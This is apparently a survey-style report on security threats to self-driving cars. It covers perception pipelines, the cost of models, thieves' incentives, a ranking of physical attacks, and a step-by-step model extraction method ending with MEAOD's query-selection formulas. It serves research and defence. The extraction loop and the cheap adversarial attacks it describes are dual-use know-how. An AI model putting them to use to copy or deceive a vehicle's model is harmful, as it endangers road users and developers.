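# Attacks on the perception and planning models of self-driving cars, and why costly data and training make them targets

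## How a self-driving car sees and plans, and where attackers can reach it

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no help from a person. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (no driver needed anywhere). Most of the cars discussed here are at Level 2 or Level 4. At Level 2, the system handles steering and speed while a person watches the road and remains responsible, as with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). At Level 4, nobody has to watch, but the system drives itself only within set limits, such as the streets of certain cities. Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs Level 4 robotaxis.

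Self-driving cars depend on learned models, which are programs trained on recorded examples instead of programmed with hand-written rules. A perception model turns sensor data into a description of the car's surroundings, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. These models are worth stealing because they are expensive to build. Attackers can also trigger mistakes in them.

### From the street to the brakes

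Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stop sign when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vehicles.

A self-driving car's sensors turn light and radio waves into raw measurements. Cameras capture images, including colour and lettering. LiDAR, a laser scanner that times the return of its own light pulses, produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures distance, angle and speed, with less spatial detail but little loss in rain or fog. Companies equip their cars very differently. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system, and eight to eleven exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla's.

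The camera images go to an object detector, a perception model that returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds. The box is a rectangle in the image, defined by four numbers. Detectors that work in three dimensions add depth and orientation. The class is a label from a fixed list. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score does not guarantee a correct answer. Here the output might be "pedestrian, 0.91" and "stop sign, 0.97", each with its box. The system then drops every box whose score falls below a threshold, so an attacker who can push a real object's score below the threshold can remove that object from the list of detections.

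Detectors often return several overlapping boxes for one object, so the system needs a way to tell duplicates from boxes around neighbouring objects. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For example, two boxes around the pedestrian might each be 100 pixels wide and 200 high, with one 20 pixels to the right of the other. Each covers 20,000 pixels. They share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000, so their IoU is 16,000 / 24,000, or about 0.67.

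The standard clean-up, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this on what remains. With a limit of 0.5, it deletes the duplicate above but keeps the box of a second pedestrian 60 pixels to the right, because the IoU is then 8,000 / 32,000, or 0.25. Some newer detectors learn to return one box per object and skip this step. Researchers also use IoU to grade detectors, and a common rule counts a detection as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn box reaches 0.5.

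Sensor fusion combines the data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, a single list of objects with positions in metres. Gupta and Passerone distinguish early fusion, which merges raw data, from mid fusion, which merges the networks' intermediate features, and late fusion, which merges each sensor's finished detections. With early or mid fusion, a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread into the merged data before anything checks it. Late fusion gives the system separate results to compare, but loses some of the benefit of interpreting the data jointly.

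Tracking links these lists over time. If the pedestrian's position shifts by 0.15 metres in a tenth of a second, the tracker records one person moving at 1.5 metres per second towards the lane. Trackers commonly wait for several consistent detections before they accept an object, and keep it briefly when a detection fails, so fooling the detector in one image may achieve nothing. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) puts the rate of recent Tesla software at about 36 images per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 0.4 metres between images, and a sign that comes into view 50 metres ahead appears in roughly 130 of them.

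Many systems also carry a detailed map and locate the car by matching sensor data against it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input, a sort of memory that frees computing power for whatever is new. The map can already include a permanent stop sign, but the car has to rely on its sensors to detect a temporary one put up that morning.

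The prediction stage uses the tracked objects and the map to forecast likely paths for the next several seconds. The pedestrian, for example, may keep walking or step back. The planner uses these forecasts and the route to produce a trajectory, which is a series of timed positions and speeds. In this scene, the trajectory has the car brake for the pedestrian and then stop again at the line. The control stage converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

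An early mistake can carry through the rest of this chain. If the detector misses a pedestrian and no other sensor fills the gap, the tracker can't follow them and the planner won't brake for them. But the car may also recover. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates model-level attacks, which make a model err in isolation, from system-level attacks, which manipulate the car's environment until the car itself breaks a safety or functional requirement. Missing a stop sign in a test image is a model-level error, because it doesn't show that the car would drive through the junction, which would be a system-level failure.

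### Modular, end-to-end and vision-language designs

The chain above is a modular system, so engineers can inspect what passes between its components and replace one without rebuilding the rest. Its weakness, as Nebot and Berrio Perez explain, is that street traffic produces more unusual situations than anyone can write rules for.

An end-to-end model is a single network that learns to turn sensor data into a planned path or driving command. Training adjusts every layer, including those that process the raw images, to reduce errors in the final output. The network therefore learns whatever internal description of the street helps it drive, which need not include a box labeled "pedestrian". The model typically learns first by imitating human drivers, then through reinforcement learning, which rewards safe and smooth driving and often takes place in simulation.

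A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a car, it can help with scenes that call for general knowledge, such as a police officer waving traffic around a crash. Some developers extend this to a vision-language-action model, which outputs a driving path as well as text.

It is harder than the labels suggest to tell what software cars on the road use, because most of the information comes from the companies. Nebot and Berrio Perez, relying partly on company accounts, report that version 12 of Tesla's software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network in 2024. They also report that version 14 was in use in the United States, Canada and South Korea by March 2026. That makes Tesla the clearest case of an end-to-end model in customers' cars.

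Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large parts of its driving system. A sensor fusion encoder turns camera, LiDAR and radar data into objects and numerical features. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road ahead. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo trains all three parts together, with error signals passing back from the decoder. It quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes a way of training and not an architecture, and by that definition Waymo's system is both modular and end-to-end.

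The vision-language model in a Waymo car only supplies hints while faster components do the driving, because the company considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness. A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. How well this layer protects against deception depends on where it gets its information about the street. If it uses the same list of objects as the rest of the system, it cannot detect that a path would hit a pedestrian who is missing from that list.

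Older methods are still used alongside newer ones. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an Nvidia system that runs an end-to-end model beside a classical rule-based stack and falls back on the classical stack when confidence drops. Mercedes-Benz planned to offer supervised driving built with Nvidia in 2026. *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), a press release from a supplier of driving systems, reports more than 250,000 production vehicles equipped, but that figure covers the company's systems in general and is not evidence that those cars run the new 40B model.

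An attack on an object detector most directly affects systems that still produce a list of objects, as Waymo's does. If a network produces no such list, the attacker has to shift the planned path itself.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want a copy of the model or its data. They can query the model and train a new one on its answers, which is called model extraction, or take the files through an insider or an intrusion. In a side-channel attack, they infer the model's structure from the timing, power use or electromagnetic leakage of the chip that runs it. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular recording was part of the training data. These attacks don't change how the car drives, although a copy can help attackers prepare an attack that does.

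Other attackers want to cause errors on the road. They use evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model so that its output is wrong, without changing the model itself. These include hiding attacks, which make the system miss a real object, and appearing attacks, which make it detect an object that is not there. One method is the adversarial patch, a computer-optimised printed pattern that makes a detector err when the pattern is in view. Another is LiDAR spoofing, which sends light to the scanner so that it records false points or loses real ones.

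Finally, an attacker may aim to corrupt the model itself. Data poisoning alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It can make the model worse in general or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a trigger the attacker chooses. A model with a backdoor still passes ordinary tests. An attacker with access to the finished model can also tamper with its weights, the numbers that training produces.

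Each attack has its place in the life of the model:

| Point in the model's life | What an attacker can do there | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling | Alter recordings or labels | Corrupted model |
| | Steal the dataset | Copy of the data |
| Training and fine-tuning | Interfere with the training process or the weights | Corrupted model |
| | Take the weights from the developer's computers | Copy of the model |
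| Software update | Substitute a tampered model | Corrupted model |
| Deployed car | Alter signs, objects or sensor signals | Wrong output on the road |
| | Query the model or measure its hardware | Copy of the model |

Gupta and Passerone classify attacks by what the attacker acts on (data, model or input). Their groups are similar, except that theft falls partly under data and partly under the model.

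The rows of the table overlap because driving companies collect training data from cars already in use. Nebot and Berrio Perez, for instance, describe a recorder in Rivian's customer vehicles that uploads events the company considers important or interesting. In principle, an attacker could stage such an event on a public road and get it into the next round of training, provided it passed the developer's selection and checking.

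### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev, who co-wrote the classification, divides knowledge into three levels.

- White-box: the attacker knows the model fully, including its architecture and weights, and can calculate how a change to each pixel would affect the output.
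- Grey-box: the attacker knows the model in part, for example its architecture, or the public model from which its developer derived it.
- Black-box: the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

An outsider attacking a production car can realistically expect only black-box access, and usually gets less information from it than a researcher would in a laboratory. In a laboratory, a black-box detector returns bounding boxes and scores for as many images as the researcher submits. A person on the pavement sees only whether the car brakes. An owner sees somewhat more, since Tesla's display, for example, shows nearby vehicles and road infrastructure, but each trial still requires driving past the altered object. The query budget, which is the number of inputs an attacker can submit, is therefore small.

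Some attackers have more than black-box access. Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that supports more than 250 car models according to Li (2024), is open source, so attackers have close to white-box access to it. An insider or a thief may have the weights of a closed system. Grey-box access may also become more common as carmakers build on public models. NVIDIA has published the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, a vision-language-action model with 34 billion parameters, and lets companies use distilled versions (smaller models that learn from the large one) in commercial products. An attacker who knew that a car used a distilled version would have the larger model's weights, though not the exact weights in the car.

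An attacker who knows little about a model can still attack it through its inputs. Gupta and Passerone judge inputs to be the most exposed part of the system in practice, because cheap objects such as patches, printed signs and light sources require no access to the model or its training. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the European Union by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, agrees that such attacks may need no access to the car's internal system, but stresses that they are complex to carry out, especially if people must not notice them. Both judgements can be right, because a sign that is easy to put up may still be hard to design if it has to deceive an unknown model. An attacker without access can design the attack on a substitute model, which imitates the victim model in the car. The attack then depends on transfer,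 which means that an attack designed on one model also works on another.

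## What a driving model costs, and who gains by attacking it

The cost of a driving model depends on how much of the car's software the term covers. Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, has estimated the cost of one pedestrian detector at about 2 million euros. A company building a whole driving system can spend that much within days.

### Where the money goes

Developers do not publish a price for their models, so the closest evidence is in their accounts. Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of a group of businesses called Other Bets. Alphabet's *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026) gives the group's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $793 million and its operating loss as $3.9 billion. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $372 million and a loss of $2.05 billion. Other Bets therefore cost about $7.1 billion to run for nine months, the sum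 of its revenue and losses.

This is only a rough guide to Waymo. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists other businesses in Other Bets, including the internet provider GFiber and the drone company Wing, and Waymo's share includes the cost of running a taxi service. Alphabet accounts separately for the shared research behind its most advanced AI models, and the item that consists mainly of this research lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Other Bets therefore probably excludes some of the cost of Waymo's Gemini-trained vision-language model.

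Wayve, a London company that develops an end-to-end model for use in other companies' cars, is an easier case because for years it did research and sold very little. City AM's *Wayve* reports that its pre-tax loss grew from £23.5 million to £41.1 million in the year to August 2023. Tech.eu's *Wayve sees leap in headcount to 650, amid expansion into new markets* (2025) puts the next year's loss at £62 million, when the company had 263 staff. The losses over the three years total about £127 million. In February 2026, Wayve raised another $1.2 billion at a valuation of $8.6 billion (Vimal, 2026).

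Neither set of accounts breaks the cost down into driving, storage, labelling, computing and validation. We can still explain why each is expensive and estimate roughly how much it costs from stated assumptions.

Test cars need sensors, maintenance and, until the system can drive alone, a trained person behind the wheel. A fleet can record ordinary streets quickly, but it may drive for thousands of hours before it encounters a particular rare event, such as a child running out from behind a bus. Some developers pass this cost on. Tesla's customers, for example, buy the cars and drive them. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says that Wayve's model learned from data spanning more than 70 countries, and that Uber will own and operate the robotaxis that use the model.

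Storage costs grow with the number of sensors. Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras. If each records ten images a second at half a megabyte per image, one car produces 65 megabytes a second, or 234 gigabytes an hour, not counting LiDAR or radar data. If a fleet of 1,000 such cars drove ten hours a day, it would produce about 2.3 million gigabytes daily. Companies therefore keep only some of the data, and they need software and staff to choose it.

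Labelling means adding the correct answers to the recordings, which for an object detector are boxes and classes. The public dataset nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with about 1.4 million three-dimensional boxes drawn for two moments per second, or roughly 250,000 boxes per hour of driving. At an assumed 10 cents per box, including checks, labelling one hour would cost about 25,000 euros. An end-to-end model needs fewer boxes because it learns largely by imitation.

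The cost of a training run is the number of processors multiplied by the hours they work and the price per processor-hour. At an assumed price of 3 euros, a detector that trains on eight processors for three days costs about 1,700 euros per run, and 200 runs to compare designs cost about 350,000 euros. If a large end-to-end model occupies 1,000 processors for 30 days, a single run costs about 2.2 million euros.

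Validation means showing that the system is safe enough. Developers can count a detector's errors on labelled images, but the important errors of a whole driving system are rare, so measuring them takes far more driving. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, the true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for human drivers in the United States, would therefore take about 300 million miles without one. Waymo's total in 2026 was a little over 200 million miles. Simulation and data on milder crashes let companies draw conclusions sooner, but after a major software change it is unclear how much the earlier miles still count as evidence.

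### Bosch's estimate of 2 million euros

The 2 million euro figure comes from Bosch (2021), a presentation for AIShield, a product Bosch sells to protect models against theft. According to Bosch, the detector took months and large proprietary datasets to develop, and the AIShield team copied it in less than two hours with a loss of accuracy below 4%. The cost estimate is based on two web pages with general price guides for AI projects, cited in a footnote, so it is not a record of what Bosch spent on this detector. Bosch's *AIShield* (2022), a later sales presentation, repeats the number under the heading "Investment" without the footnote.

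The estimate is still plausible. At the assumed prices above, 40 hours of labelled recordings and 200 training runs cost 1.35 million euros before salaries. But Bosch had a commercial reason to present the model as expensive and the theft as easy. In *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars* (2021), Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues, who disclose that they develop AIShield, report an IoU of 96.1% for an original pedestrian detector and 85.7% for the copy. That gap is wider than 4%, although the two documents may use different measures.

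The figure is also a poor estimate of what a driving system costs, because a detector is only one of the components a car needs. Wayve lost more than thirty times that amount in a single year.

### When theft pays

A thief who cares only about money should steal a model when

*V* > *C* + *p* × *F*

where *V* is what the copy is worth to the thief, *C* is the cost of taking it, *p* is the probability that someone catches the thief, and *F* is the penalty in that case. *F* covers damages and fines as well as any business the thief loses.

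If a reseller can earn 400,000 euros from the copy, a fifth of Bosch's estimate of the development cost, and taking the model costs 50,000 euros, the theft makes 350,000 euros before any penalty. If the thief also has a 10% chance of getting caught and the penalty is 2 million euros, the expected penalty is 200,000 euros, which leaves an expected profit of 150,000 euros. The theft stops being profitable on average once the chance of getting caught reaches 17.5%.

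The table varies these numbers. All of them are assumptions, in euros.

| Case | *V* | *C* | *p* × *F* | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| An update to the original halves the copy's sales | 200,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | −50,000 |
| Buyers can turn to a free model | 100,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | −150,000 |
| Free model, but only a 1% chance of getting caught | 100,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

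Bosch's claim that the copying took less than two hours affects only *C*. Even if *C* were zero, the thief in the third case would still lose 100,000 euros. Fast copying makes theft attractive only if the copy is worth something, and there are several reasons to expect a driving model to lose value in a thief's hands.

A stolen copy goes out of date as the developer releases new versions. Tesla went from version 12 of its driving software to version 14 in about two years, so someone who had stolen version 12 would have been selling an outdated product for much of that time. A thief could steal each new version, but would pay *C* and risk getting caught every time.

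A thief who copies a driving model also doesn't get the company's fleet, or what the company keeps learning from it. Lekkala and colleagues describe a cycle in which more use of a product brings in more data, which leads to better models and then to more customers. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026), and it keeps finding its system's weaknesses through those rides.

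A model is also hard to move to another car. A network that has learned from 13 cameras in fixed positions may need retraining if the cameras sit elsewhere, and the new owner would have to validate it again. A model like Wayve's, which the company trains on many kinds of vehicle so that different carmakers can use it, is easier to move and therefore more useful to a thief.

Free alternatives limit what a stolen model can sell for, because nobody has a reason to pay a thief more than it would cost to bring a free model up to the same standard. Buyers can already choose openpilot or the distilled versions of Alpamayo 2 Super. Besides the pedestrian detector, Lekkala and colleagues at Bosch copied a traffic sign classifier that they had trained on GTSRB, a public collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Anyone who wanted that classifier could have trained one on the same images instead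 of stealing it.

Open data has limits, however. nuScenes contains about five and a half hours of driving, and its standard licence allows only non-commercial use. A dataset that small cannot contain many of the rare events that developers spend so much to find. Open resources therefore reduce the value of an ordinary detector much more than the value of a large private archive or a complete system that already drives without a person supervising it.

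They matter least to someone who wants to deceive a particular car. That attacker needs to know how the victim model errs, and a free model with different errors may be a poor guide. The extraction method affects how good the copy has to be and how many queries it takes to make. But the copy only has to stay accurate until the attack, and it does not have to be good enough to sell.

### Who would want a copy, or the data behind it

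Bosch's 2021 presentation names insiders and cybercriminals as the likely attackers in model extraction, with discontent and profit as their motives. Others could also benefit, and what makes an attack worthwhile differs for each group.

A rival developer is best placed to use a stolen model because it already has cars, engineers and a validation programme. It may gain more from the design and training methods than from the weights. It also has the most to lose, since a court can award damages or block a product. Waymo, for example, sued Uber in 2017 over files that an engineer had taken.

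Resellers have less to lose. Lekkala and colleagues expect them to offer the copied model as a cheap service, and note that intellectual property law on AI is still developing and differs between countries. A reseller can choose a country where the risk is low, as in the last row of the table. But resellers would struggle to find customers, because carmakers answer for the safety of what they sell and few could put a detector of unknown origin into a car.

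A state might want a model to help its own industry, or want the recordings for intelligence. It has little reason to fear a foreign court, so *p* × *F* is close to zero and theft can be worthwhile even if the copy has little market value. There is little evidence of how often states steal from developers of self-driving cars. In its 2022 presentation, Bosch lists state-sponsored attacks as a risk for factories, but for autonomous vehicles it lists only stolen algorithms and malfunctions.

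An extortionist can profit even if the copy has no market value, because the victim may pay to keep the material private. How much the victim would pay depends on the lawsuits, fines and lost trust it expects from a leak. Recorded driving data suits extortion better than model weights, because a leak would also expose people who have no connection with the company.

Fleets record faces, number plates, front doors and private driveways, together with the time and place. Robotaxis also record where passengers get in and out. Repeated recordings of the same street can show when somebody leaves home and who visits, even though a single recording may reveal little. A government may want images of the roads around a military base or a power station, regardless of their value for training a driving model.

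The recordings also keep their commercial value longer than a model does. A company can train its next model on last year's data, and a recording of a rare near-miss will be as useful for training in two years as it is now. A thief with the raw recordings can train a model for a different car, although differences in sensors make this harder. If the developer discovers the theft, replacing its model won't restore the anonymity of the people in the recordings.

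It is hard to establish how common such thefts are. Bosch quotes a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of organisations had experienced an AI privacy breach or security incident, and 27% of those cases were malicious attacks. That would mean about one organisation in nine had experienced a malicious attack. The survey covers organisations in general, and its figures do not separate model theft from other incidents.

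### Why someone would deceive a car

A thief hopes to go unnoticed, but someone who deceives a car wants it to do something visible. What they want it to do depends on their motive.

An attacker committing fraud needs an incident that looks like the car's fault. For example, the attacker might try to make a robotaxi brake for no reason so that an accomplice behind can run into it and claim compensation. The attacker must time the braking reliably and hide its cause from investigators. Robotaxis are poor targets for this fraud because they record their surroundings, including the accomplice's car.

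A competitor, an investor betting on a fall in the share price, or an opponent of robotaxis may sabotage a company's fleet to make it look unsafe or stop it running. One filmed failure could be enough, even if nobody is hurt. Bosch associates data poisoning with thrill-seekers and hacktivists, who are motivated by satisfaction and ideology, and the same motives could lead people to alter a road sign.

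An attacker who wants to injure a passenger or a pedestrian has the hardest task, because the model's error must also lead the car to make a dangerous manoeuvre at the right moment. Such an attacker has simpler means, since a heavy object on a fast road endangers any car, with or without a learned model. A deceptive pattern is worth the extra effort only if the attacker wants to affect many cars of one type or wants the result to pass for an accident.

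### A ranking of attacks by how likely people are to use them

An attack's success in the laboratory does not show that anyone would attempt it on a street. In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) of the University of California, Irvine, tried to measure the risk of such attacks, which they define as the likelihood that someone will use them in real life. They surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against perception models and sorted them into eight types.

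Their example of an effective but unlikely attack uses laser light. The attack had a high success rate in experiments, but the equipment costs about $10,000, is hard to carry, and is visible to everyone on the street.

Chakraborty and Chen propose seven metrics: the attacker's knowledge of the system, effectiveness, robustness to conditions such as weather, deployability, stealthiness, the attacker's cost, and the level at which researchers tested the attack (component, simulation or whole vehicle). So far they have scored only deployability, stealthiness and cost. Each gets a value of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with 1 most favourable to the attacker, and they multiply the three values to get the risk score. An adversarial patch, for example, is easy to deploy (1), somewhat conspicuous because its pattern looks like noise (2/3), and cheap (1), so its score is 0.67 (1 × 2/3 × 1).

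| Attack type | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a road object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage sticker over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Object with an altered 3D shape | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
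| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound that disturbs the camera | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The attack at the top involves no optimisation. It can be an ordinary poster of a person, which a camera-only model may mistake for a pedestrian. Anyone with a printer can make one, and by the roadside it looks like an advertisement. LiDAR gives a car a way to detect that the "pedestrian" is flat, so this result applies mainly to cars that use only cameras.

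The scores are an index, not probabilities. If they were probabilities, the score of 1 for printed images would mean that an attacker is certain to use them. Multiplying the three metrics also assumes that they influence an attacker independently, but a person with $10,000 to spend may well have the skills to carry out a difficult attack too. Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and say that proper ones would require a user study.

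If effectiveness became a fourth metric, printed images would still rank well above lasers, even with the lowest value for printed images and the highest for lasers. Printed images would score 0.33 and lasers 0.04. Third place is much less certain. If 3D printing became cheap enough to move altered objects from high to medium cost, their score would rise to 0.67, level with patches and ahead of camouflage. The table in the policy brief that accompanies the study (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*) leaves out altered objects, so officials who read only the brief would not learn that they came fourth.

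### Attacks in public traffic

There appears to be no confirmed public record of anyone outside research using an optimised pattern or signal against a car in public traffic. The Irvine survey drew on research papers and did not count crimes. Lekkala and colleagues write that there have been multiple attacks on the machine learning systems of Tesla and other large companies, but for Tesla they cite a research study, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, published in 2019 by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent.

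The lack of cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. If a patch made a car miss a sign, the miss would look like an ordinary detector failure. To recognise an attack, investigators would need the camera images, the model's outputs at that moment and preferably the patch itself, which the attacker could have removed within minutes. Failed attempts would leave even less evidence. The record supports only the conclusion that such attacks have not become common or harmful enough for companies or the police to identify one publicly.

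By contrast, crude interference that requires no knowledge of a car's models is well documented. In San Francisco in 2023, activists stopped robotaxis run by Waymo and its then rival Cruise by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd in the same city set fire to a Waymo car in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025.

A cone on the bonnet would score about 0.33 by the Irvine method, because it is cheap and easy to place but impossible to hide. That would rank it below adversarial patches, even though people have used cones on real robotaxis and no patch attack is on record. Low stealthiness is a drawback only if the attacker wants to stay hidden, and the activists in San Francisco wanted people to watch.

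## Copying a model by querying it, and using the copy to deceive the original

Model extraction copies a model using only its answers to the attacker's queries, without access to its weights or training data. Tramèr and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2016 by attacking models that companies offered as online services, where any customer can submit an input and get a prediction back. A detector in a car offers no such service, which greatly affects how far the laboratory results apply to cars.

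### The extraction loop

Suppose an attacker wants to copy a detector that finds pedestrians, cars and traffic cones.

1. The attacker gathers street images without labels, for instance from a public dataset.
2. They send some of the images to the victim model and record the boxes, classes and scores it returns.
3. They train a substitute model on these images, with the victim's outputs as the labels.
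4. They run the substitute on the remaining images and pick those on which it is least certain.
5. They send these images to the victim, add the new outputs to the training set and go back to step 3, until the query budget runs out.

Active learning means choosing the next images to query by how uncertain the substitute is about them. This saves queries because the substitute learns little from images it already handles well.

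If *f* is the victim, *g* the substitute and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the images, the attacker looks for the weights of *g* that minimise

*L*(*g*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₁)) + … + *L*(*g*(*x*ₙ), *f*(*x*ₙ))

where the loss *L* measures how far the two outputs differ. Ordinary training minimises the same sum with human labels in place of *f*(*x*). Developers also use this procedure on their own models, to distil a large one into a smaller one, and they have the advantage of seeing the large model's internal values.

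### An accurate copy can be a poor guide to the victim's errors

*Play the Imitation Game* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists three standards for a copy. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the victim model for every input, which is rarely achievable for a large network. A high-accuracy copy is correct about as often as the victim. A high-fidelity copy gives the same answers as the victim, including the wrong ones.

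Suppose a victim model finds 90 of 100 pedestrians and misses ten in dark clothing. One copy also finds 90 but misses a different ten, so it agrees with the victim on only 80 of the 100. A second copy finds only 85, missing the same ten as the victim and five more, so it agrees with the victim on 95. A reseller would want the first copy because it finds more pedestrians, but someone planning to deceive the victim would learn more from the second because it agrees with the victim more often.

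Similar scores can also arise without copying, since two models that learn the same task often behave alike. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) accounts for this by adding a third model to the comparison, trained from scratch with the victim's algorithm but without imitating the victim. The task was Cart-Pole, a simulation in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Copies behaved very much like the victim when the attacker used a training algorithm from the same family as the victim's, but rarely earned high rewards when the algorithm came from a different family. A driving planner is far more complicated than a Cart-Pole controller, so these results are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could copy one.

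### How many queries a copy takes

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker has images from the victim model's own field, images from another field, or no real images. The last case needs the most queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), Truong, Walls and colleagues copied image classifiers using artificial images that a second network generated during the attack. Their copies reached 99% of the victim's accuracy on photographs of house numbers after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after 20 million.

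Those attacks used the probability that the victim assigned to each class. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) copied a model using only its top class for each query. They limited themselves to 8 million queries, compared with 4 billion for an earlier method under the same restriction. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes extraction harder but does not prevent it.

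An attacker with suitable images and a good starting model can copy an image classifier with 10,000 queries. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) copied a classifier that was 78.4% accurate on Caltech256, a collection of images of everyday objects. Their copy reached 78.1% when it started from weights that a public model had learned on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Without those weights, the same attack with the same number of queries produced a copy that was 20.1% accurate. Much of the knowledge that seems stolen in such experiments may therefore come from the free model the attacker started with.

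The same study shows how much information the scores carry. The victim was a classifier of clothing images in ten classes, and the attacker had no images from one class. The copy still recognised 92.9% of the items in that class, because the victim had given the missing class small scores on other images. When the researchers removed every image on which that score exceeded 10%, the figure fell to 86.0%. With eight classes missing, the same restriction lowered the figure from 68.7% to 16.9%.

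### MEAOD, an attack on object detectors

Most extraction research concerns classifiers, which give one answer per image. An object detector returns a variable number of boxes, and clean-up steps such as non-maximum suppression discard part of what the network computed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed an extraction attack on detectors in *MEAOD*. They knew of only one earlier attack of this kind, Imitated Detectors, which generated query images with a text-to-image model. They thought those images had poor-quality objects and missing backgrounds.

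The attacker can query the victim model through an online interface, which returns bounding boxes, classes and confidence scores. The attacker knows which classes the model detects and has a pool of unlabelled images that resemble its training data. In the grey-box version, the attacker also knows the model's architecture.

**Choosing images.** The attacker runs the current substitute on each unused image and gives every detected object two uncertainty scores. The classification score is

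*U*c = *C* × (1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂))²

where *C* is the objectness, meaning the substitute's confidence that the box contains any object at all, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are its two highest class confidences. Take two boxes with an objectness of 0.9. If the top confidences in one are 0.50 for "pedestrian" and 0.45 for "cyclist", the score is 0.9 × 0.95², or about 0.81. If they are 0.95 and 0.02 in the other, it is 0.9 × 0.07², or about 0.004. The ambiguous box scores almost 200 times as high.

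The localisation score, *U*p, measures how much the substitute's proposed boxes for an object differ in where they place it. The attacker takes the most confident box, computes its IoU with each of the others, and adds up the values of 1 − IoU. If there are two other boxes, with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

The attacker multiplies the two scores for each object and adds the products over the image. If both boxes have a localisation score of 0.6, the ambiguous one contributes about 0.49 and the clear one about 0.003. The attacker then queries the model with the images that have the highest totals. This method favours crowded scenes because they have more objects to add up. An object of uncertain class contributes nothing if all its boxes coincide, because its localisation score is then zero.

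**Rare classes.** An attacker's pool may contain thousands of cars and hardly any traffic cones. After the active-learning stage, the attacker counts the objects in each class, searches the web for images of the rare ones and ranks the results by

*S* = α × mean confidence + spread of confidences × image size

where α is a weight and the confidences are the substitute's objectness values for the boxes in the image. A high mean suggests that the picture resembles the victim's kind of scene. A large spread suggests that some objects stand out clearly from the background. With a budget of 10,000 queries, 6,000 go to images from the active-learning stage and 4,000 to images from the web.

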